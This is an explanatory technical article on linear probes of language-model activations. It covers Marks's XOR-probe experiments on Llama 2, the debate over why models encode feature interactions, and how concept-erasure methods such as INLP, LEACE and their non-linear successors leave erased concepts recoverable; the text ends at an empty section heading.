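Marks considered the film-review prompts poorly suited to such experiments, so he used two datasets from his earlier work on truth. One has about 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country, and the other has their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three features: the name, whether it contained "not", and whether the statement was true.

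| Name | Statement | True | Alice XOR not | Not XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | yes | no | yes |
| Bob | The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | no | yes | yes |
| Alice | The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice | The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | no | no |

The last column has a natural meaning, namely whether the city really is in the country mentioned. A model would need this fact to judge the statement, so it would be no surprise if a probe could read it. Marks chose "Alice XOR not" because it has no such meaning.

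He recorded the layer 14 activations at the full stop that ends each text. Information about the name can reach the full stop only if earlier layers have copied it there from the start of the text. He then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%.

The probes for Alice XOR not had perfect or near-perfect accuracy. A probe that detected only Alice OR not would score 75%. With about 600 test statements, the standard error of that score is less than 2 percentage points, so luck in drawing the test set cannot explain the result.

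Marks next centred the plain and the negated statements separately. Let a be +1 for Alice and -1 for Bob, and n be +1 for negated statements and -1 for plain ones. The average activation for each combination is μ + aα + nβ + anγ, and centring subtracts μ + nβ, which leaves aα + anγ. If γ were zero, these averages would reduce to two points, α and -α. The XOR would be true for half the statements at each point, so the baseline for tight clusters would fall from 75% to 50%.

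After this step, probes could still read "Alice XOR not" and "not XOR true", but they could no longer read negation itself accurately. Because n is the product of a and an, centring had left negation in the same position as XOR in a parallelogram.

Principal component analysis roughly showed how salient each feature was. Negation lay along the first component and the name along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth component onwards. The interaction vector was therefore probably shorter than the two main effects, as it must be for Shah's reply about transfer to hold. One commenter doubted that the difference was large enough to explain why probes transfer as well as they do. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

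In one variation, Marks moved the name to the end of the text and read the activation there. In another, he had the model generate random text, then appended "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". He found accurate XOR probes every time.

If such results hold in general, a linear probe could seem to detect truth in a model that encodes only words and their interactions. For example, the XOR of "the review contains the word great" and "the appended answer is positive" is a good guide to whether the answer is wrong, though it depends only on the presence of two words. Marks suggested that combinations like this could explain why CCS worked on small models, which he doubted could understand the prompts.

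### Shuffled weights and small samples

An activation with thousands of coordinates might contain a direction for almost any combination by chance. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter matrix of Llama 2 13B and repeated the experiment. Shuffling destroys what the model learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights.

Probes could still recover the name and the negation, since even a shuffled network receives the same input vector each time a word appears. The XOR probe did not beat the 75% baseline, and probes could not recover truth either. Marks concluded that the XOR in the trained model was not an accident of high dimensionality.

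Another commenter disputed this inference, arguing that a trained network might develop general representations that make many functions easy to read, even functions it does not use, and that a shuffled network would lack those representations. If so, XOR probes should be less accurate in earlier layers, where the network has done less of the processing that builds them. Marks worked at layer 14, so his results do not test this prediction.

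The shuffled network should contain some interaction, because nearly every non-linear neuron that receives both features produces one. In simulations, random networks made XOR readable when the input repeated each feature many times. Marks's result means only that the interaction was too weak for his probe to find. The probe had about 2,400 training examples for 5,120 coordinates, so it could easily miss a short γ.

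A probe trained on so few examples overfits easily, but Marks measured accuracy on test data, which overfitting normally lowers. Overfitting can therefore make the probe miss a weak interaction, but it cannot by itself produce a near-perfect score.

Commenters also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, although a probe that has learned nothing useful should score about 50%. Marks attributed this to the way he had split the data. Suppose that ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set happens to contain more of the true ones, the test set will contain more of the false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance.

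The training and test sets were therefore not independent, and this flaw makes the XOR result look worse than it should. Every statement about a city has a negated version with the same name in front, and the two always have opposite values of Alice XOR not. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises cities will get the one in the test set wrong. But memorising cities would help a probe for the name alone, because both versions have the same name.

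Marks later repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that scores far below 50% would not occur with more data. Each input consisted of text generated by the model, then either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". It was harder than he had expected to read from the activation whether the second-to-last word was "true", possibly because he recorded the activation one position later.

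This made the rerun a weak test of the claim, which applies only when a probe can read both single features. Marks thought that a proper test would need features that a probe can read clearly but that do not depend on single words. Even 10,000 examples are few for a space of 5,120 dimensions, where a linear probe can perfectly fit about 99% of all possible labellings of that many points in general position.

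### Attempts to repeat the result

One researcher tried a similar experiment on an unnamed internal model, using 100,000 Amazon product reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes scored over 90% on the name and on the review's sentiment, but their scores on the XOR of the two varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The researcher reported the result as preliminary and had low confidence in it.

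A score of 75% does not rule out an interaction. Suppose a probe can read the name perfectly but the sentiment only 90% of the time. Without any interaction, it could still answer "yes" for all of Alice's reviews, which is right half the time, and classify Bob's by sentiment, which is right 90% of the time, for an average accuracy of 70%. The extra 5 points could reflect a weak interaction, or sentiment could have been more readable than this example assumes. Either way, the result was far below the near-perfect scores on Llama 2.

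The discrepancy could come from the model or from the data. Marks's statements were short and nearly identical in form, and one commenter suspected that longer and more varied text would not give the same result. Another predicted that models combine very salient features, such as the presence of a particular word, with many other features, but don't do so with less salient ones. The failure fits this prediction, since the sentiment of a long review is less obvious than the presence of the word "not". Combining features selectively in this way would also keep the number of combinations manageable.

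The evidence from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, is weaker still. Researchers who tracked XOR probes during its training found an accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and only after 16,000 training steps. With many layers and training stages tested, a single score above the baseline could be due to chance.

There appears to be no published direct replication on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later evidence is indirect and comes from Laurito and colleagues in 2024. They assumed that models give XOR its own direction and cited Marks in support, so their derivation is not independent confirmation. More useful are their plots of Mistral 7B's activations, in which the first principal component of the differences between paired texts separated the prompts by the random word after ordinary centring. As with Chinchilla, this implies an interaction between the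 word and the answer that was highly salient once centring had removed the effect of the answer.

### Why a model might encode such combinations

Shah divided the possible explanations into those in which the model encodes XORs because they are useful and those in which the XORs are side effects of something else. He expected both kinds to be partly true.

One argument is that a direction for XOR is useful because it gives later layers access to every yes/no function of the two features. Shah added that it is hard to know what helps a model predict text. XOR with "not" may be what the model needs to represent the effect of a negation, so it might compute this for many features and use only some of the results. If so, combinations with "not" should be common, and more useful combinations should be more salient.

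Marks replied that "true XOR banana" is clearly useless. If training encourages such combinations, it must do so indirectly, by producing a general procedure that computes many XORs before it is clear which ones will matter. But that procedure would already compute useless XORs of two features, so uselessness cannot explain why XORs of more than two features are absent.

The writer gwern thought such a procedure was plausible because the early layers of a language model have little information about what the later layers will need. The early layers might therefore compute many varied functions for later layers to select from. gwern compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed, largely random network transforms the input and training adjusts only the readout.

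If this explanation is right, useless XORs should disappear from a model whose predictions are nearly perfect, and from one that researchers have compressed by removing weights or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Deleting these XORs from an ordinary model should impair its ability to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. The XORs should also appear in early layers, but Pythia-70M exceeded the baseline only in its last layer. Marks had considered a similar idea and noted that it explains combinations of words, such as Alice XOR not, better than combinations with truth, which the model has to compute first.

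A commenter called Hoagy proposed that the model's computation of a changes slightly when b is present, and that a probe can recover XOR from that change even though the model never computes XOR itself. In the notation used here, this would mean that the model encodes a along α + γ when b is +1 and along α - γ when b is -1. Any systematic difference between these two directions gives a non-zero γ.

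Attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, could produce such a difference. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads. Suppose that a head gives the name a raw weight of 10 and ten other words a raw weight of 1 each, so the name's share is 10/20, or 1/2. If the sentence also contains "not", with a raw weight of 10, the name's share falls to 10/30, or 1/3. If the head adds the vector v for Alice and -v for Bob, its contribution is

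a(5/12 - n/12)v

This includes an interaction of -v/12, but it points along the same line as the main effect, so a linear probe still can't read XOR. If a second head ignores "not" and adds u for Alice and -u for Bob, the total main effect of the name becomes u + 5v/12, which is no longer parallel to the interaction. If u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the main effect has length 13/12 and the interaction has length 1/12. The interaction contributes 1/169 as much variance as the name, but a probe can read it if the activations scatter little in that direction.

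Hoagy's explanation predicts that XORs have low salience, meaning that inputs lie close to the probe's boundary. It also predicts some XOR signal even in small models, and a stronger signal when a model must compute more features with the same components. Hoagy suggested testing this on a small artificial task with no reason to compute XOR, or on a network whose weights researchers set by hand. *Compressed Computation* later offered a related explanation, in which XOR becomes readable in a small network that learns only AND.

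Marks gave the most weight to a different kind of side effect. Detecting some conjunctions is useful to a model. For example, "the first name is Michael" and "the last name is Jordan" together identify a particular person, and a neuron that detects this conjunction also makes the XOR of the two names readable. The conjunction of "Alice" and "not" isn't meaningful, but many other features might each correlate slightly with it, beyond their correlations with "Alice" and "not" separately. A probe could add up these weak signals.

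This explanation would need about 540 features to separate the two classes with 99% accuracy, if each feature shifts up or down by a tenth of its standard deviation depending on the XOR, and their noise is independent. Marks thought it would be surprising for so many features to correlate with a meaningless combination, or for a few to do so with little noise. The explanation does account for the result from the shuffled network, which computes nothing useful and so has no such features to add up.

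None of these experiments intervened on the interaction to see whether the model's output changed, so they cannot distinguish XORs that the model uses from those that only a probe recovers. Hoagy suggested disabling the components that compute *a* and checking whether the XOR remained, but expected the result to be hard to interpret, because this might also remove a genuine XOR feature or leave enough of *a* for a probe to reconstruct the XOR.

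### Whether accidental interactions fade

Explaining XORs as side effects does not by itself resolve Marks's objection about the number of combinations, because an accidental XOR could itself interact with other features. Shah therefore postulated that accidental interactions become weaker as they involve more features. A model with 100 features might then encode up to 4,950 pairs but few larger combinations. This would also explain why single features are more salient than XORs.

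Some neurons behave this way. For three features coded +1 and -1,

ReLU(a + b + c) = 3/4 + (a + b + c)/2 + (ab + ac + bc)/4

The coefficient is 1/2 for each single feature, 1/4 for each pair and 0 for the triple product abc. The last is 0 because ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2. The s/2 term contains only single features, and the |s|/2 term can't contain abc because it stays the same when all three features change sign, while abc does not.

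Changing the neuron's constant can remove the fading. ReLU(a + b + c - 2) is 1 when all three features are +1 and 0 otherwise, and its coefficients for single features, pairs and the triple are all 1/8. Neurons that respond only to specific combinations therefore produce interactions among many features as readily as among few. Whether the postulate holds for a language model depends on what kinds of neurons it has and how their contributions add up.

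The rate of fading also matters, and Shah did not specify one. Suppose each additional feature shortens an interaction vector by a factor of 13, as in the attention example, and a model has 1,000 independent, balanced features. Each pair then contributes 1/169 as much variance as a single feature, but the 499,500 pairs together contribute almost three times as much as all the single features. The pairs would contribute less in total only if each pair's vector were less than about 1/22 as long as a single feature's, or if most pairs had no interaction.

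Marks pointed out that some XORs are highly salient, which is difficult to explain if they are accidental. One example is truth in a contrast pair, which is the XOR of two simpler properties, or the negation of that XOR. Shah answered that the salient XORs are the useful ones, and that the postulate covers only XORs that aren't useful. Marks then asked how a model could make only the useful XORs salient unless it recorded which features were basic. Shah thought the model didn't need such a record, because training could give larger weights to the computations that improve predictions.

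It is not always clear which features count as basic. In the city data, Alice XOR not XOR true combines three features, so the postulate predicts a weak interaction. But the last two, not XOR true, together indicate whether the city is in the country mentioned. If the model computes this directly, the same combination involves only two features, and the postulate predicts a stronger interaction.

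## What is left after a concept is erased linearly

Hoagy suggested disabling the components of Llama 2 that compute a feature and checking whether its XORs remain. A simpler way to remove a feature is to edit the activations directly, which researchers call concept erasure. They use it to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender, to hide sensitive information in data they share, and to test whether a model's output depends on a concept. Most erasure methods are linear, meaning they remove what a linear probe could read. If the concept interacts with another feature, the interaction stays in the activations, and a slightly more flexible probe can use it to recover the concept.

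### From subtraction to LEACE

The simplest method subtracts the group mean from each activation, as in the centring step of CCS. This requires knowing the concept's value for every input, including new ones.

Projection needs labels only for the data used to fit it. Given a direction u of length 1, it replaces each activation x with x - (u·x)u, which has no component along u. Using a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as u is often not enough to erase the concept linearly. Suppose the activation is (r, r + h), where h is the concept and r is an independent feature, both +1 or -1. A probe that subtracts the first coordinate from the second recovers h exactly. Projecting out that probe's direction leaves only the sum of the coordinates, 2r + h, which still correlates with h.

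Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the process. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out its weights, trains a new classifier on the result, and continues until accuracy falls to chance. In the example, removing the remaining correlation with h would require a second projection, which would also delete r.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, did without classifiers. They proved that the following three statements are equivalent:

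- For every convex loss, no predictor of the form Wx + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- All groups have the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.

The proof that equal means are sufficient relies on a convex loss, for which the loss at an average score is never higher than the average of the losses. Replacing every activation with its group's mean therefore cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the groups have the same mean, the predictor gives every input the same score after this replacement, so the original predictions were no better than a constant guess.

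Equal means are also necessary. Logistic regression uses cross-entropy loss. At the best constant guess, the slope of this loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the group means. If the means differ, small weights along that difference lower the loss.

When h is balanced and independent of the other features, the difference between its group means is twice its main effect. Its interactions average to zero in both groups, so the theorem doesn't require an eraser to change them.

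Many maps make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear map, plus a constant, that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a two-valued concept, it is

x' = x - c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x - μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the concept. In the example, c is (0, 1) and the fraction works out to h, so LEACE turns (r, r + h) into (r, r). Projecting out c would have given (r, 0), a larger change.

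When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

### Recovering an erased word

For the earlier prompts that end in "Banana" or "Shed", let h be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, let v be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 otherwise, and suppose that the activation is (h, v, hv). If the four combinations are equally common, c is (1, 0, 0) and Σ is the identity matrix, so both LEACE and projection along the mean difference delete the first coordinate.

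| Word | Answer | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (h = +1) | positive | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Banana (h = +1) | negative | (1, -1, -1) | (-1, -1) |
| Shed (h = -1) | positive | (-1, 1, -1) | (1, -1) |
| Shed (h = -1) | negative | (-1, -1, 1) | (-1, 1) |

The mean of the remaining coordinates is (0, 0) for both Banana and Shed, so the condition of the theorem holds. But the product of those coordinates still gives h, because v · hv = v²h and v² is always 1. The erasure has turned a tetrahedron into a square with the Banana prompts on one diagonal and the Shed prompts on the other, so the word is now the negated XOR of the two remaining coordinates.

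A probe with one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons recovers it perfectly:

h = ReLU(v + hv) + ReLU(-v - hv) - 1

For Banana prompts, v and hv are equal, so one neuron outputs 2 and the other 0. For Shed prompts, they cancel and both neurons output 0. A network's later layers also contain non-linear neurons, so the network itself could rebuild the concept after someone erases it from one layer.

As with any XOR, a linear rule can still get three of the four combinations right. One such rule answers "Banana" when v + hv - 1 is positive. This score is 1 and -3 for the two Banana prompts and -1 for both Shed prompts, so the rule gets only the Banana prompt that scores -3 wrong.

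This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses. The rule's logistic loss is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, because the score of -3 is wrong by a wide margin. Belrose and colleagues also state the theorem as a form of fairness, in which every linear classifier has the same average output for each group. That holds for this rule's raw scores, which average -1 for both words, but not after thresholding, when the rule answers "Banana" for half the Banana prompts and none of the Shed prompts.

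The theorem also allows accuracy above 75%, because equal means rule out only perfect accuracy. Suppose there are two equally large groups. In the first, 99% score 1 and the rest score -99, while everyone in the second scores 0. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99.5% correctly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much a non-linear probe can recover from real activations. They took the output vectors of four vision models for photographs from CelebA, a dataset of faces labelled with attributes such as smiling. They erased one attribute at a time with LEACE and trained new probes to recover it. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. Averaged over 85 pairs of an attribute to erase and an attribute to keep, the results for the erased attribute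 were:

| Probe | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new faces | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new faces | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first figure follows from the theorem and would be the same for any data. On new faces, the estimated means are slightly off, so a little linear information remains. The neural network's high scores show that the attribute remains available non-linearly, but not necessarily through products of features, since two groups with equal means can also differ in other ways, such as the spread of their activations.

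### What it would cost to erase the products too

Applying LEACE to h again would change nothing, because neither v nor hv correlates with h. A researcher could instead erase hv as a second concept. Doing so leaves only v, which carries no information about the word, but requires a label for v on every training input and removes a second dimension.

It may also remove something useful. In CCS, for example, it could remove the truth of a text, which is the product of the appended answer and the review's sentiment.

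Deleting v and keeping hv would also hide h, but only from someone who doesn't know v. He and colleagues use this case to show that even statistical independence from a concept may not be enough to hide it. If two independent fair coin tosses determine a sensitive attribute and a task label, their XOR is independent of the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can use the XOR to work out the attribute.

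The list of terms to erase grows quickly with the number of other features. For two features v and r, the terms that contain h are h, hv, hr and hvr. Erasing only the first three isn't enough, because it can leave (v, r, hvr), whose product is h. Any two of these coordinates give no information about h, but all three together determine it.

Each further feature doubles the list, so k other features give 2ᵏ terms containing h. If each term has its own direction, 12 other features would give 4,096 directions, as many as an activation in Mistral 7B has dimensions, and erasing them all would leave nothing. Restricting the list to h and its pairs would shorten it to 101 terms for 100 other features, but this would be safe only if larger combinations are negligible, as they would be under Shah's postulate about fading interactions. The researcher would also need labels for all these features, including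 ones nobody has thought of.

### When the concept correlates with the task

So far, the concept has been independent of everything else. In practice, people often want to erase a concept because it correlates with what they are trying to predict. Linear erasure can then make the prediction less accurate and still leave the concept in the representation.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen with INLP even under favourable conditions. They assumed that the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates and that the concept can be classified perfectly from its own coordinates alone. A probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, still uses the task's coordinates if they help separate the examples closest to the boundary.

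Suppose the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents profession. The training data contain (1, 1) and (3, -1) for one gender and (-1, -1) and (-3, 1) for the other. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies gender perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the coordinates has a margin of √2, so training that maximizes the margin favors it. Projecting out that probe's direction turns (g, p) into ((g - p)/2, (p - g)/2), so both new coordinates mix gender and profession.

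Suppose two new people with the same profession are at (3, 1) and (-3, 1). After the projection, their second coordinates are -1 and 2. A profession classifier that uses only the sign of that coordinate gave them the same answer before the projection, but now gives them different answers because of their gender. Another round of INLP would delete the only remaining dimension. Kumar and colleagues show that, in general, each round shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

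The experiments covered natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another), sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets, and a synthetic task. As the correlation between concept and task rose, INLP removed more of the task's features, until the classifier did no better than chance. When a classifier didn't use the concept at all, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. Training the network against an adversarial probe worked no better, and for most datasets left about as much of the concept as ordinary training. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the original model relied on the concept.

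Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, tried to solve the problem by training two probes together, one for the unwanted concept and one for the task, and requiring their weight vectors to be perpendicular. In the gender example, the two maximum-margin probes would be 45° apart, so this constraint would rule them out. The method alternates between finding task directions and concept directions, projecting each one out before finding the next. It stops when statistical tests indicate that a new direction belongs to neither the task nor the concept.

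Holstege and colleagues report that this method separated concept from task better than earlier methods on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA and the language dataset MultiNLI. The method does not address interactions. In the example (h, v, hv), with v as the task, it would remove h and keep v and hv, because hv doesn't help a linear probe predict either label.

LEACE avoids the failure in the gender example, where the group means, (2, 0) and (-2, 0), differ only in the gender coordinate. It has problems when the concept is more common in one task class than in the other. He et al. studied this with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

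Suppose the activation is (t, d), where t is 1 if the image shows a tube and -1 if not, and d is 1 if the patient has a collapsed lung and -1 if not. Both values of each variable are equally common, and t and d agree in 90% of images. The mean activation is then (1, 0.8) with a tube and (-1, -0.8) without, and LEACE returns (0, d - 0.8t). The second coordinate averages zero in both groups, but among patients with a collapsed lung it is 0.2 with a tube and 1.8 without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell whether there is a tube. The diagnosis is also harder to read, because the gap in the second coordinate between the two most common groups, patients with both a tube and a collapsed lung and patients with neither, has shrunk from 2 to 0.4.

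He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If the concept and the task correlate, linear erasure over the whole dataset must either delete the linear signal for the task or leave linear information about the concept within at least one task class. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the concept's mean difference within each task class. In the worked example, this removes both h and hv when v is the task. It leaves any information about the concept that can be inferred from the task label.

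The table gives their results for RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays. The first row is for an attacker who also knows the diagnosis.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

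TC-LEACE restored most of the performance the linear probe had lost under LEACE, but neither method stopped the attacker. A neural network could also still recover most of the diagnostic information that LEACE hid from the linear probe. The evidence on tubes without a collapsed lung is thin because each test set has only 34 such images.

Subtracting group means can make a concept easier to recover than if nothing had been erased. If the activation contained only the diagnosis d, subtraction would turn it into d - 0.8t, which adds the tube label. He and colleagues tested such a method, which others had proposed for medical images. Across three vision models, it raised a neural network's AUROC for the tube, within the same diagnosis, by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

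### Non-linear erasure

One can extend linear erasure by applying a fixed set of non-linear functions to the activations and erasing the concept linearly from their outputs. A kernel does this implicitly. For example, a degree-two polynomial kernel would add the product of v and hv to the worked example, so an eraser could find h there and remove it.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that kernelized erasure removed gender reasonably well when the probe used the same kernel as the eraser. Other non-linear probes could still recover it, because a different kernel corresponds to different functions. For example, with activations (v, r, hvr), no polynomial of degree two correlates with h, so an eraser with a degree-two polynomial kernel would change nothing, while a polynomial of degree three recovers h exactly.

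Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aimed to protect against any non-linear probe. Their method trains an encoder to transform the activations, with a penalty on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the new activations and the concept. HSIC adds up the squared correlations between functions of the activations and functions of the concept, and for suitable kernels it is zero only if the two are independent. Lowering this penalty competes with keeping useful information, so the method works in small steps. After each step, it rearranges the activations so that the next encoder can find information about the task more easily.

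Akbari and colleagues tested the method on data that included language models' activations for short biographies, from which they erased gender before predicting profession. They report higher task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, and a smaller loss of accuracy with more capable models.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to projections because flexible non-linear maps may damage information unrelated to the concept. They looked for a projection after which the groups have matching distributions, a stricter condition than equal means. In the worked example, projecting (v, hv) onto the diagonal would give 2 or -2 for Banana and always 0 for Shed, so the means would match but the distributions wouldn't. Projecting onto v would make both match. They described non-linear erasure as largely an open problem.

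In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also use HSIC but pair the encoder with a decoder. The encoder turns the activation into an erased version, and the decoder must reconstruct the original from the erased version and the concept's value. They prove that if the erased version is independent of the concept and reconstruction is perfect, it keeps as much information about the activation as any concept-independent version can. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, and it does not guarantee that training will produce such an erased version.

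The theorem does not determine which information a later user can read from the encoder's output. In the worked example, an encoder that outputs v satisfies both conditions, since the decoder can compute hv from v and h. An encoder that outputs hv also satisfies them, since the decoder can recover v as h · hv. But someone who has hv but not h learns nothing about v.

Simai and colleagues report that, on the biographies, their method retained more information about profession than a version of Obliviator trained with profession labels, although theirs used none. Such tests cover only the probes the researchers tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear probe without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

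### How far erasure makes a probe ignore a nuisance

Erasure can also make a probe for one concept less sensitive to another. Klein (2026) tested this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* using pairs of concepts, a target the probe should measure and a nuisance it should ignore. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the probe ignores the nuisance. For example, if both concepts are coded 0 or 1, a score equal to the target and one equal to the target plus half the nuisance both rank every example with the target above every example without it, so both have an AUROC of 1.

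Klein therefore edited the texts so that only the nuisance changed and measured the shift in the probe's score. The measure is the average shift divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes, and it is positive if the score moves the way the training correlation predicts. A value of 0 means the edits have no net effect, and a value of 1 means they move the score as much as changing the target would.

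The study used five settings:

- CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, with sentiment about the service as the target and sentiment about the food as the nuisance. People had written the edited reviews.
- Short Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and the presence of words such as "not" and "never" as the nuisance. A language model rephrased the reviews, for instance replacing "doesn't work" with "fails".
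- The same kind of Amazon reviews, with references to the writer, such as "I" and "my", as the nuisance.
- Biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the nuisance.
- Online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance.

Two language models judged whether each edit had changed the nuisance and left the target alone. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance instead. Klein kept only the edits that both judges accepted, which were 41% for the restaurant reviews, 58% and 68% for the two Amazon settings, and 93% for the biographies. For the comments, the share was only 13% or 29%, depending on the direction of the edit, so Klein reported that setting separately. As a control, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms.

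The probes used activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over each text. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. Klein compared ordinary logistic regression with a version that first projected out the nuisance's mean difference within each target class. Another condition used ordinary probes and training texts in which nuisance and target were uncorrelated.

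| Sensitivity to the nuisance | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, erased | Qwen, uncorrelated | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, erased | Gemma, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | -0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | -0.01 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.07 | -0.01 |
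| Toxicity / group mentioned | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

With the ordinary probe on Qwen, changing only what a review said about the food moved the service score 83% of the way to the other class. Erasure reduced sensitivity in every row, but the score still moved about a third of the way. Collecting uncorrelated training texts worked better than erasure wherever the ordinary probe was clearly sensitive.

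Erasure barely reduced accuracy on the biographies and the Amazon reviews. AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on the restaurant reviews, but the result was too uncertain to establish that the probes were equally accurate. AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the comments.

Under the same training correlation, probes surprisingly became more sensitive to first person than to negation. Negation occurs in 64% of the negative Amazon reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while first-person references are about equally common in both. The probes' reliance on a nuisance came mainly from the correlation in the training sample, and a nuisance with no natural link to the target could affect them strongly.

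It is unclear why some sensitivity survives erasure. Poor estimation is a more likely cause than an interaction between food and service. The activations have thousands of coordinates, but of the 2,000 training texts, only about 100 in each target class had the less common value of the nuisance. An interaction is a poor explanation because Klein's eraser removes the food difference separately for good and bad service, which covers both the interaction and the main effect. Another possible cause is that editing a review changes its activation in a different direction from the one that separates naturally occurring reviews.

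When Qwen's probes for service were trained on uncorrelated texts, the median net shift was 0.07 but the median absolute shift was 0.25, so individual edits moved the score in opposite directions. An interaction with a third feature would produce this pattern. The synonym control gave only 0.06, but its edits were smaller than the human rewrites, so the comparison is rough.

Klein tested only linear probes, so the study doesn't show how much of the nuisance a non-linear probe could recover. The two judges often disagreed, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty.

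### When linear erasure is enough

LEACE guarantees that a linear classifier trained on the erased activations with a standard loss learns nothing about the concept, if the means are accurate. This is useful when only such a classifier will use the activations. Holstege and colleagues work in this setting, where a linear layer makes the final prediction.

Even there, the guarantee covers the concept overall, but not within each task class. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for biographies and measured the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognised members of each profession. The gap, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This fits the later proof by He and colleagues, since gender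 and profession correlate and the new classifier could use the gender information that remained within each profession.

Linear erasure can also show that a model relies on a concept. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones. This order matters because a layer can turn leftover interactions back into a linearly readable concept, which the next eraser removes. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model must have been using something that the erasers removed.

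The size of such an effect is harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. Losing information about parts of speech cannot explain the whole increase, so the erasure probably also disrupted other computations.

If erasure has no effect, the conclusion is weaker still, because the model may have rebuilt the concept from interactions. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear methods may nevertheless suffice for neural networks, which seem to encode many features as directions. Recovering the word in the worked example takes two neurons with suitable weights, and there is no particular reason to expect them in a network that never encountered erased activations during training. A network that continues to train after the erasure could learn them, but Belrose and colleagues leave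 open whether training would get around linear erasure by encoding the concept non-linearly.

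## Untrained networks and vision transformers

If a network has enough neurons, a linear probe can recover an erased word from its interactions even when the neurons' weights are random rather than suited to the task. This works because the probe learns its own weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. High probe accuracy may therefore reflect the network's size rather than anything it learned. One way to check is to probe untrained networks.

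### What random neurons make readable

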